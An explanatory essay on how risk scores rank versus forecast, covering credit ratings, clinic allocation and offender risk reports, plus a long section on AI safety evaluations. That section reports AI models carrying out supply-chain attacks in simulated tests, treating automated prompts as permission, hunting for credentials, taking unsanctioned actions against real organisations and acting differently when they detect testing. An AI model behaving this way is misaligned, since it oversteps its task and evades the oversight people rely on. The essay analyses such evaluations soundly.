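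Their example uses smooth curves, but a simpler one works the same way. Two towns, North and South, have 100 residents each. In North, 50 people have an 80% risk of an illness and 50 have a 40% risk. In South, 50 have a 60% risk and 50 have a 20% risk. Each person's score equals their true risk, so the score is perfectly calibrated in both towns, and its AUC is 0.71 in both. On average, 60 people in North and 40 in South will fall ill, so South has 40% of the cases. A clinic offers preventive care to the people with the highest scores.

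| Places | Places for North | Places for South | South's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 33% |

Petersen and colleagues suggest, as one possible standard, that each group's share of the places should match its share of the cases. Here, as the number of places grows, South gets none, then too many, then too few. No change to the score could fix this without making some of its probabilities wrong.

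They found a related effect in a model that predicted depression diagnoses from demographic data. Its AUC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.75 across groups. People in groups where the AUC was higher tended to get more extreme scores, so they reached the top of the list sooner.

Whether the standard is right is a moral question. If the clinic reserved 20 of its 50 places for South, it would reach 36 people who would otherwise fall ill, rather than 40, and a northerner with an 80% risk could object to losing a place to a southerner with a 60% risk. Even an accurate score can't settle how to share places. Petersen and colleagues note that scores adjusted to meet the standard are no longer estimates of risk. A clinic that wants to reserve places should therefore do so with an explicit rule and leave the forecasts unchanged.

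### Adding up risks and comparing different kinds

The water company also has to decide how much money to set aside for repairs, which it can't calculate from a ranking. At £100,000 a burst, the expected cost for the year is £300,000 under the high forecast and £30,000 under the low one. Because some years are worse than average, the company might want a reserve that is large enough in at least 95% of years. If the mains fail independently, that reserve has to cover five bursts under the high forecast and one under the low.

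Comparing different kinds of risk also requires real quantities. If another department scores the pumps on its own 0-to-100 scale, a pump at 85 may be far more or far less likely to fail than a main at 85. Merging separate rankings requires a common measure, such as the probability of failure within the year.

### What a credit rating means

Credit ratings serve all of these purposes. Rating agencies grade companies, governments and individual debts by the likelihood of repayment, from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC and below. Investors call BBB and above "investment grade" and everything lower "speculative grade".

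The agencies describe the grades as a ranking. According to Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024), ratings do not "imply or convey a specific statistical probability of default". The 2022 edition called them "ordinal measures of credit risk". S&P Global Ratings (2009) described its ratings as relative rankings rather than measures of absolute default probability.

Credit ratings are rankings based on more than the chance of default. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) says a rating reflects both the chance of default and the loss that would follow. S&P treats the chance of default as the main factor but also considers who gets paid first, how much lenders would recover and how suddenly the borrower's position could worsen.

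S&P also gives its grades some absolute meaning. It aims for each grade to represent roughly the same creditworthiness whether the borrower is a Canadian mining company or a Wisconsin school district. To keep grades comparable, it links each one to an economic crisis that a borrower with that grade should survive. A borrower rated BBB should survive a 3% fall in national output with unemployment at 10%. A borrower rated AAA should survive a crisis like the Great Depression in the United States, when output fell by 26.5% and unemployment reached 24.9%. But S&P doesn't assign probabilities to these crises, so the grades still don't specify default rates.

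### A good order with moving rates

S&P judges its ratings mainly by whether higher grades default less often. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025) measures this with the Gini ratio, which is 0% for a random order and 100% for a perfect one. For defaults within one year, the ratio was 89.4% in 2024 and has averaged 82.9% since 1981. For defaults within seven years, the average is 69.2%. On the usual definition, the Gini ratio is twice the AUC minus one, so the one-year figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.91. KBRA, a smaller agency, also found that default rates generally rose as its ratings fell between 2011 and 2025.

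The ranking is very good compared with the other scores described so far, though the worst grade makes the task easier. Of the 130 companies that defaulted in 2024 and had a rating at the start of the year, 97 were already rated CCC/C. Nearly 60% of all defaults that year were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gives its lenders materially less than promised. Anyone forecasting defaults would have to specify whether these exchanges count.

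The default rate for each grade changes much more than the order of the grades does. The table gives S&P's figures for the share of companies that defaulted within the year.

| Rating | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | Average, 1981–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 0.00% | 0.49% | 0.55% | 0.00% | 0.14% |
| BB | 0.20% | 0.82% | 0.76% | 0.59% | 0.56% |
| B | 0.25% | 4.09% | 10.87% | 0.86% | 2.93% |
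| CCC/C | 15.24% | 27.27% | 49.46% | 22.83% | 26.12% |

In each of these years, companies with lower grades defaulted more often. But the default rate for B companies rose more than fortyfold between 2007 and 2009, and a B company in 2007 was less likely to default within the year than a BBB company in 2009.

Suppose a lender earns £3 on each £100 loan that is repaid and loses £60 on each one that defaults. Under the threshold rule, it should refuse any borrower whose chance of default is above 3/63, or 4.8%. The long-run average default rate for B companies is below that threshold, but their rate in 2009 was more than twice the threshold. To apply the rule, the lender needs a forecast of the economy as well as the rating.

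### Capital rules that put numbers on grades

Bank regulators nevertheless attached fixed numbers to the grades. Under the standardised approach of Basel II, the international capital rules of 2004, a bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight and held capital equal to at least 8% of the result.

| Company's rating | Risk weight | Capital for a £100 loan |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | £1.60 |
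| A+ to A− | 50% | £4 |
| BBB+ to BB− | 100% | £8 |
| Below BB− | 150% | £12 |

These rules treated the scale as more than a ranking, because they required 7.5 times as much capital for a B loan as for an AA one. On S&P's long-run averages, B companies default about 150 times as often as AA companies. The two ratios need not match, since capital is meant to absorb unusually large losses, not average ones. But the weights were fixed from year to year, so they suited a grade whose risk is fairly stable better than one whose default rate can rise fortyfold in two years. The rules also gave BBB and BB companies the same weight, although BB companies default about four times as often.

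Basel II gave AAA securities backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages, the same 20% risk weight as loans to AAA companies, so a bank could hold equally little capital against either. That was reasonable only if AAA meant the same level of risk for both.

### Mortgage securities from 2007 to 2009

A AAA rating meant something different for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from pools of other debts. In those years, the debts were often mortgage securities. Nate Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, reports that S&P had estimated a 0.12% chance that a AAA CDO would default within five years. According to S&P's internal figures, about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

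S&P's figures for all structured finance show a smaller rise. The one-year default rate for AAA securities went from 0.04% in 2007 to 0.53% in 2008, while no AAA company defaulted in either year. The grades mostly stayed in order, with 2008 rates of 0.57% for AA, 0.87% for A, 1.26% for BBB, 4.21% for BB and 12.84% for B, although AA+ securities, at 0.35%, did better than AAA ones. A test of rank order would therefore have shown little wrong with the scale, even though the AAA default rate had risen thirteenfold.

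An invented pool of ten mortgages shows how a ranking can be right when the probabilities are wrong. Each mortgage has a 10% chance of default. A junior security loses money if any of them defaults, and a senior one only if at least five do. If the defaults are independent, the senior security has a 0.16% chance of a loss. Now suppose that a housing crash happens one year in ten, and that each mortgage has a 55% chance of default in a crash year and a 5% chance in other years. The average for each mortgage is still 10%, but the senior security's chance of a loss rises to 7.4%. It is still much safer than the junior one, which has a 46% chance. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would forecast each mortgage correctly and rank the two securities correctly, but would underestimate the senior security's chance of a loss by a factor of about 45.

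### The agencies' defence

The agencies argue that people misread the ratings. S&P expects default rates in every grade to rise in a recession, and it says that treating a grade's average default rate as a probability misuses its statistics. It judges the ratings by their order, which largely held.

This is a good answer to the complaint that B companies defaulted more often in 2009 than in 2007, but it is much weaker for the mortgage securities. Critics such as Silver can reply that S&P had stated a probability for AAA CDOs, and that it was wrong by a factor of more than 200. The agencies also use default rates themselves. S&P Global Ratings' *RFC Process Summary* (2019) describes how it sets target default rates for each grade when it rates CDOs, and Moody's definitions include a section on idealised probabilities of default. S&P Global Ratings promotes its ratings on its website with three-year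 default rates of 0.91% for BBB companies and 12.41% for B ones, even though it warns investors against treating such figures as a guide to the future.

S&P's crisis scenarios offer another way to check its AAA ratings. US unemployment peaked at about 10% in 2009, which matches S&P's scenario for BBB and is far below the 24.9% in its scenario for AAA. A AAA security that defaulted in those conditions had not met S&P's own standard for the rating. S&P published the scenarios only in June 2009, after many of the failures, and says they guarantee nothing. The crash also hit housing harder than the rest of the economy, but a housing crash is the main thing a mortgage-backed security needs to survive.

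S&P's remaining argument is that only data from several economic cycles can show whether the same grade means the same risk in different markets. S&P Global now has records that long. They give average five-year default rates of 0.34% for AAA companies (1981 to 2024) and 3.49% for AAA structured finance (1976 to 2024). Much of the gap probably comes from one crisis, so it may overstate the difference for securities issued today. Moody's now adds "(sf)" to its structured finance ratings to warn that they may not behave like other ratings with the same letters, though it still aims for them to perform about equally over the long run.

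## Risk scores in AI safety and evaluation

Credit rating agencies can check their grades against decades of defaults. AI evaluators have a much shorter record, and they hope never to observe some of the harms that worry them most, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. They still publish percentages, levels and grades, and readers have to decide what each one means.

### Safety benchmarks

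A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure how often AI models behave unsafely. Many benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and the score is the share that a model refuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate.

Some benchmarks present this rate as the probability of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues ask designers to call it an "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" instead, because it describes a model's answers to one set of prompts. A model that refuses 89% of a benchmark's requests may refuse a much higher or lower share of the harmful requests that real users make.

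A benchmark can support a ranking because every model is given the same prompts, but the ranking may not hold under other conditions. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested only for known risks with known triggers, and 143 relied on single exchanges. A model that refuses more one-off requests may still comply sooner in a long conversation.

Yu and colleagues also want benchmark designers to report uncertainty and justify their severity scales, for example by explaining whether the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Only 36 of the benchmarks they reviewed distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The review cites CVSS as an example of good practice, although the arithmetic behind CVSS scores is disputed.

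### From refusal rates to expected harm

Yu and colleagues bring a benchmark rate closer to a forecast by multiplying it by how often the situation arises in real use. They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and the frequency of each kind of request from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

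| Kind of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real queries | Answered per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 81% | 0.05% | 9 |
| Hate or toxicity | 68% | 0.14% | 45 |
| Sexual content | 50% | 5.93% | 2,965 |
| Violence or extremism | 49% | 0.79% | 404 |

GPT-4o refused sexual and violent requests at similar rates, but it would answer seven times as many sexual requests because users make them more often.

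Yu and colleagues say that this step preserves the ranking of models, which is true for each kind of request but not for the total. Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of all requests in the benchmark and Llama 3 8B refused 71%, but Llama refused more of the sexual requests (80%, compared with 69% for Opus). Across the four kinds of request in the table, the method gives about 2,000 harmful answers per 100,000 queries for Opus and 1,370 for Llama, so the overall order depends on the mix of requests.

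The calculation assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark requests, and that WildChat's users resemble everyone else. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is biased and claim only to show rough magnitudes.

In a second example, they estimate what copyright violations might cost a company whose chatbot has 1,000 daily users making ten queries each. GPT-4 Turbo gave in to about 0.6% of copyright requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. About 0.95% of WildChat queries contained a jailbreak. For every 1,000 takedown notices, copyright holders file about two lawsuits, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives:

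0.6% × 0.95% × 0.2% × 3.65 million queries × $31,591 ≈ $13,000 a year

Yu and colleagues round each factor and get an expected loss of about $10,000. But their typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few enormous awards, and an expected loss should be based on the ordinary average. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected loss is 13 times higher. The method is useful for finding which numbers matter, and here the size of the largest awards matters more than any plausible error in the benchmark.

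The example also undermines their recommendation to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. A model that fails 0.6% of the time under attack fails on only about 0.006% of all queries if one query in a hundred is an attack.

### Company risk levels

AI companies assign risk levels to their own models. OpenAI's levels are High and, above it, Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The level describes what the model can do but not how many novices would try, how many would succeed or over what period, so it is not a forecast of attacks.

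The levels form an order within one kind of danger, and the company uses them to decide when to add safeguards. The order may not hold across different kinds of danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that companies may unintentionally set thresholds at different amounts of risk for different capabilities. A model rated High for biology could therefore be much more or much less dangerous than one rated High for cybersecurity.

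Anthropic has described the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "low" and "very low". These words are closer to a forecast because they describe the risk itself, but they are as vague as Tetlock's "could" and "might". One person may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, and those figures call for different precautions if the harm could kill thousands of people. If Anthropic rates the risk "very low" for one model and "low" for the next, readers learn that it thinks the risk has grown, which is a ranking based on its own judgement.

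### Grades for safety frameworks

After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a mark between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with 25% for "partially addressed" and 50% for "moderately addressed", and took weighted averages that counted four areas equally. The table gives the top five.

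| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |

The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices.

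Stelling and colleagues graded what each company's framework commits it to do. They could not check whether the company does it or whether the process works. Anthropic's grade of 34% therefore does not mean that it has a 34% chance of avoiding a disaster, or that it is four times as safe as Cohere. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. A company could also earn a good grade for a clearly defined danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. The grades also leave out how capable the models are, so a company with a weak model and a poor framework may cause less harm than one with a powerful model and a better framework.

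As a ranking of written commitments, the grades are informative at the extremes but unreliable for close pairs. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, but if the score for analysing risks counted double, OpenAI would lead by 32.2% to 31.6%. Other raters order the companies differently. Meta scores one point more than Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other published material, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking is also partly out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they graded.

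Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could make the industry substantially safer, but this assumes that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. Testing that assumption would require outcomes from many companies, and there are only twelve.

### An attack rate from a simulation

Test frequencies look more like forecasts because they measure how often a model did something. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would attack software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The runs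 took place in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

If AISI repeated the test under the same conditions, 29.2% would be a reasonable but perhaps imprecise forecast of Astra's attack rate. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If AISI used 48 runs per model and the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol.

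For the order to hold in real use, Astra would also have to attack more often than Sol on the tasks people give them, with safeguards on. If the safeguards stopped 95% of Astra's attacks but only half of Sol's, Astra's rate would fall to 1.5% and Sol's to 3.2%, reversing the order. The order could also reverse if one model detected more often that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

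The rate would hold outside the test only if real tasks offered the same temptations. If one real task in 10,000 offered them, and nothing else changed, Astra would attack in about three tasks out of every 100,000. People supervising the model would also have to respond as AISI's software did. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which a human supervisor could have refused. The software automatically told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval.

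Other tests rank the two models in the opposite order. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions while browsing or doing office work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which reviewers' systems flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, but flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

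These results can all be right because the tests measured different behaviour in different settings. They are evidence against any single ranking of the two models by how likely they are to misbehave. The office tests are more relevant to choosing a model for editing documents, and AISI's tests are more relevant to choosing one for security research.

### Obstacles to a forecast

Rare events are hard to forecast from tests. If a model fails in none of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could therefore still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million tasks a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, all randomly sampled from real tasks.

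Most tests also differ from real use in ways that can raise or lower the result. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol always failed. This is strong evidence of a difference in ability on that network. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the attack was easier because no security team was watching, AISI had turned off one of Windows's protections, and a configuration error let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. On the other hand, AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could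 improve the model's results.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the runs it takes to be real. The measured attack rate would be 2%, a fifth of the rate to expect when the model believes the situation is real. The test could also overstate the rate if the model attacks more freely because it has realised that nobody can get hurt. AISI calls models' awareness of being tested the main limitation of its supply-chain results, and repeating the test would not remove this limitation.

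Safeguards and defences also keep changing. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the behaviour AISI saw, so the rate for the public version depends on how well they work and on each later update. AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy soon proved wrong. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

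Real incidents would be the best check on a forecast, but only if we know how much people used the models. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations during its tests. This shows that such behaviour can affect people outside a simulation, but we can't calculate a rate or rank the models without the number of runs for each.

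In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents per unit of use, like road deaths per mile driven. They built an incident index from media reports of incidents, lawsuits, and moderation figures from two companies, and a usage index from user numbers, messages, computation and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The fall appeared in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources.

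Trout and colleagues give no absolute rate because their sources count different things as incidents, including accounts that Anthropic banned, perhaps before any harm, and copyright lawsuits. The counts also depend on what people choose to report, as in the OWASP comparison. If journalists lose interest in routine failures, the ratio falls even though the models are no safer. In the only comparison within one company, the ratio changed much less, falling about 12% as OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and messages grew 5.8-fold. Risk could rise even if incidents really became less frequent, since Trout and colleagues think the worst ones are becoming more severe.

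### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers can sometimes estimate a failure rate before they have seen a failure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can measure the chance of a particular dangerous answer even if it never appears in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used such probabilities to predict a model's behavior over many more queries than had been tested.

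The method relies on the fact that the highest chance of a bad answer to any one query rises predictably as the number of queries grows.

| Share of queries | Chance of a dangerous answer is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (extrapolated) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (extrapolated) | 1 in 10 |

A tester who asked 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But if the pattern continues, a service that receives 100,000 different queries will probably receive one that produces the dangerous answer one time in ten when asked repeatedly.

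Jones, Tong and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They compared their predictions with results on a larger set of queries, which is real evidence for the forecasts. But the method solves only the problem of sample size. The new queries still have to resemble the test queries, which they may not if a user invents a new jailbreak, and the model and its safeguards have to stay the same. The method also predicts dangerous answers rather than harm, so someone still has to estimate how many of those answers lead to harm.

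### Risk models built on expert estimates

A quantitative risk model is meant to cover the whole path from an AI model's abilities to the harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into describing the steps of a scenario and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. A benchmark score is one of several inputs to such a model.

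SaferAI has built nine models of cyberattack risk. Each multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, nine security experts estimated how these quantities would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

In a made-up example, 50 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes £500,000 of damage, so the expected damage is £10 million a year. If each of these four estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the combined uncertainty is a factor of nine, which gives a range of about £1.1 million to £90 million.

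Comparisons of risk can be more reliable than estimates of total damage. If one AI model raises an attack's chance of success from 2% to 3% and another raises it from 2% to 4%, the second adds twice as much damage as the first. This holds for any number of attackers, as long as neither model changes that number or the damage per successful attack. For the same reason, a risk model can help a defender find the step in an attack where better protection would prevent the most damage.

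The output has the form of a forecast, with an event and a time horizon, but SaferAI had not checked it against real incidents when it described the models. The calculations also treat the factors as independent and defences as fixed, although profitable attacks would attract more criminals and make companies spend more on security. Breaking the question into parts helps experts agree on what they are estimating, but they may still disagree about how the parts combine, even if they agree on every part. The evidence so far supports using these models to compare scenarios and expose assumptions, but not using their totals to decide how much money to set aside.

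### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds

People disagree about whether companies and regulators should still act on such estimates. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm. For example, the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's High, depends on what the model can do.

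Supporters of risk thresholds argue that harm is what society cares about. Touzet and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks themselves, because the outcome also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. They outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

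Koessler and colleagues accept the principle but doubt the estimates. AI has caused few large incidents to learn from, its developers have a poor understanding of why it fails, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. Capability tests are much less uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are enough to show that it passes a threshold such as "breaks into this network more than half the time", but they help little in estimating how much damage criminals will do with it next year.

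Supporters of risk estimates reply that a capability threshold also depends on an estimate of risk, though an unwritten one. A company that adds safeguards at one level of ability but not at a lower one has decided that the lower level is safe enough without them. If the company states its estimate, outsiders can challenge it. Supporters also cite the first large American study of nuclear accident probabilities, which drew fierce criticism after it appeared in 1975 but had identified small failures as a major source of danger. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such a failure. The comparison has limits, since engineers design a reactor from parts whose failures they can record, while developers train an AI model without knowing in detail how it works.

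Koessler and colleagues respond to the worry about convenient estimates by suggesting that regulators could check the figures, require outside assessors, or give different steps of a scenario to different people. These measures would make results harder to manipulate but would not supply the missing data.

Koessler and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. The case for this still holds, because an estimate may be too rough to show which side of a threshold a model is on. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of nine cannot reliably separate the two, though it could show that a model with an estimated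 risk of 60% is unacceptable.

Caputo and colleagues would choose the method according to the danger. They favour numerical tiers for cybersecurity, where organisations already report attacks and small harms are likely to appear before large ones. Where the uncertainty is too wide for numbers, they would use a set of described scenarios, and where even that is impossible, they would use capabilities. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since Jonas Schuett co-wrote both this proposal and the case for relying on capability thresholds, and Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray co-wrote both it and the case for risk modelling.

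## How to report a risk score

Someone usually has to explain a risk score to a person who did not produce it. Varela and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 211 people who had reported for jury duty. Each read a short tutorial on Static-99R, the score for men with a sexual offence, and then a description of one man whose score was either 1 or 6. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* gives the wordings used in the study.

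| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Low" risk | "High" risk |
| Relative risk | Three-fourths the rate of the typical sex offender | 2.91 times the rate of the typical sex offender |
| Reoffending rate | 9.4% rearrested within five years | 31.2% rearrested within five years |

Each participant saw only one of these six versions and rated how likely the man was to reoffend, how dangerous he was and how strictly he should be supervised. The researchers combined these ratings. People who read a category rated the man with a 6 clearly riskier than the man with a 1. The difference was small among those who read a relative risk, and those who read a reoffending rate gave the two men almost identical ratings, according to a second summary, Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*.

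The participants' existing beliefs probably explain much of this. Across all six versions, 95% of them expected the man to commit a new sexual offence within five years. To someone with that expectation, 9.4% and 31.2% are both surprisingly low, and anyone shown only one has nothing to compare it with. The word "high" implies a comparison. Relative risks include one too, but almost 80% of those who had just read "three-fourths the rate of the typical sex offender" said the man was more likely than other offenders to reoffend.

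The categories conveyed the order of risk, but didn't necessarily give people an accurate idea of its size. The man labelled "high" got his highest ratings from people who saw the label, although 69% of men with his score had no new arrest for a sexual offence within five years.

Later experiments produced mixed results on how much the format matters. Hilton and Helmus (2020) tested 676 people online and found that reoffending rates did help them tell high risk from low. Adding a graph helped further, especially with percentiles, and relative risks made people think the risk was higher. Lehmann, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) adapted the jury experiment for 166 people in *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*. Participants responded to the man's risk level, but the format made no detectable difference. Adding measures of participants' personality and attitudes raised the share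 of variation the researchers could explain from 9% to 34%.

### Evaluators who choose the figure

The person writing the report may also have a preferred answer. For *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (2015), Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 experts who assess men for possible detention after their sentence ends. Experts who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour rates from routine samples, a five-year horizon and confidence intervals, while those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to favour rates from high-risk samples and a ten-year horizon. The reporting practices of experts employed by state agencies were closer to those of the prosecution's experts.

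Under the 2021 norms, a man with a score of 6 has a 17.6% chance of reoffending with the choices the defence usually makes and a 37.3% chance with those the prosecution usually makes, and both figures can be accurate.

The survey can't show whether working for one side changes how experts report, because lawyers may hire experts whose habits already suit them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes an experiment that gives better evidence that it does. Experts scored the same four offenders, and those who believed the prosecution had hired them judged the men more dangerous than did those who believed the defence had hired them. A fixed reporting format would stop experts from adding to this bias by choosing among the figures afterwards, but it would not remove the bias from the scoring.

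### Giving all the measures together

The Static-99R workbook by Helmus and colleagues advises evaluators to use one reporting template for each setting and not to change it to favour a position. It says that reporting the risk level, percentile, relative risk and reoffending rates together is often the least biased approach. It also allows evaluators to report only one or two of these measures if they suit the decision and everyone in that setting uses them consistently.

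Some research supports this advice. Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* (2009), a review of research on risk communication, found that the most accurate messages expressed a risk in several ways. The workbook's own evidence that the combination works best is a conference paper, and Helmus also co-wrote the experiments of 2020 and 2023. But a fixed set of measures also prevents an evaluator from leaving out the inconvenient ones, which is a reason to use it even if it isn't what readers understand best.

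The measures have to fit together, though, and in the workbook's model report they don't quite. It gives the average five-year reoffending rate in routine samples as "between 5% and 15%", and the rate for men with a score of 6 as 3.8 times that of men in the middle of the distribution. A reader who multiplied the two would get 19% to 57%. The report's own range for a score of 6 is 16% to 20%, because the rate for men in the middle is only 4.6%. Giving the 4.6% next to the ratio would prevent this mistake.

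The model report also interprets the range of 16% to 20% as meaning that between 16 and 20 of 100 men with the same score would be charged or convicted. That confuses uncertainty about the average rate with variation between groups of men. Even if the true rate is exactly 17.6%, the number in a group of 100 will fall between 16 and 20 only about half the time. A better wording would be "we estimate the rate at 18%, and it is probably between 16% and 20%".

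The workbook's templates are also right to give both sides of each rate, how many men reoffended and how many did not, and one includes a warning that nobody can infer a reoffending rate from a percentile. Public Safety Canada's review gives a reason to use the same denominator throughout a report. Most people think a risk of 1,286 in 10,000 is worse than one of 24.14 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as high.

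### Language models that put risk into words

Software now writes some of these explanations. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine language models turn a forecast into words. Each model received a scenario, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and 100 numbers that imitated the output of a forecasting system. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

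The paper's main measure is called calibration, but it tests order. It checks whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and it deducts marks for phrases the model never uses. A model that used "virtually certain" for every chance of 65% or more could get full marks if it used the other six phrases in order for lower chances. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78.

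A separate check compared the phrases with the probabilities that experts attach to them, which is closer to testing a forecast. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average, and the other models' by 24 to 41 points. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only one point. Telling the models the most likely value did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than reading the numbers.

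All the models did much worse at describing certainty, where even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, but the test was probably too harsh. No simulated forecast had a standard deviation above about seven percentage points, so "completely uncertain" was never a sensible description. A model that sensibly used only three of the seven phrases could score at most 0.65, even if it put every answer in the right order. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead scored the answers against the spread of each forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

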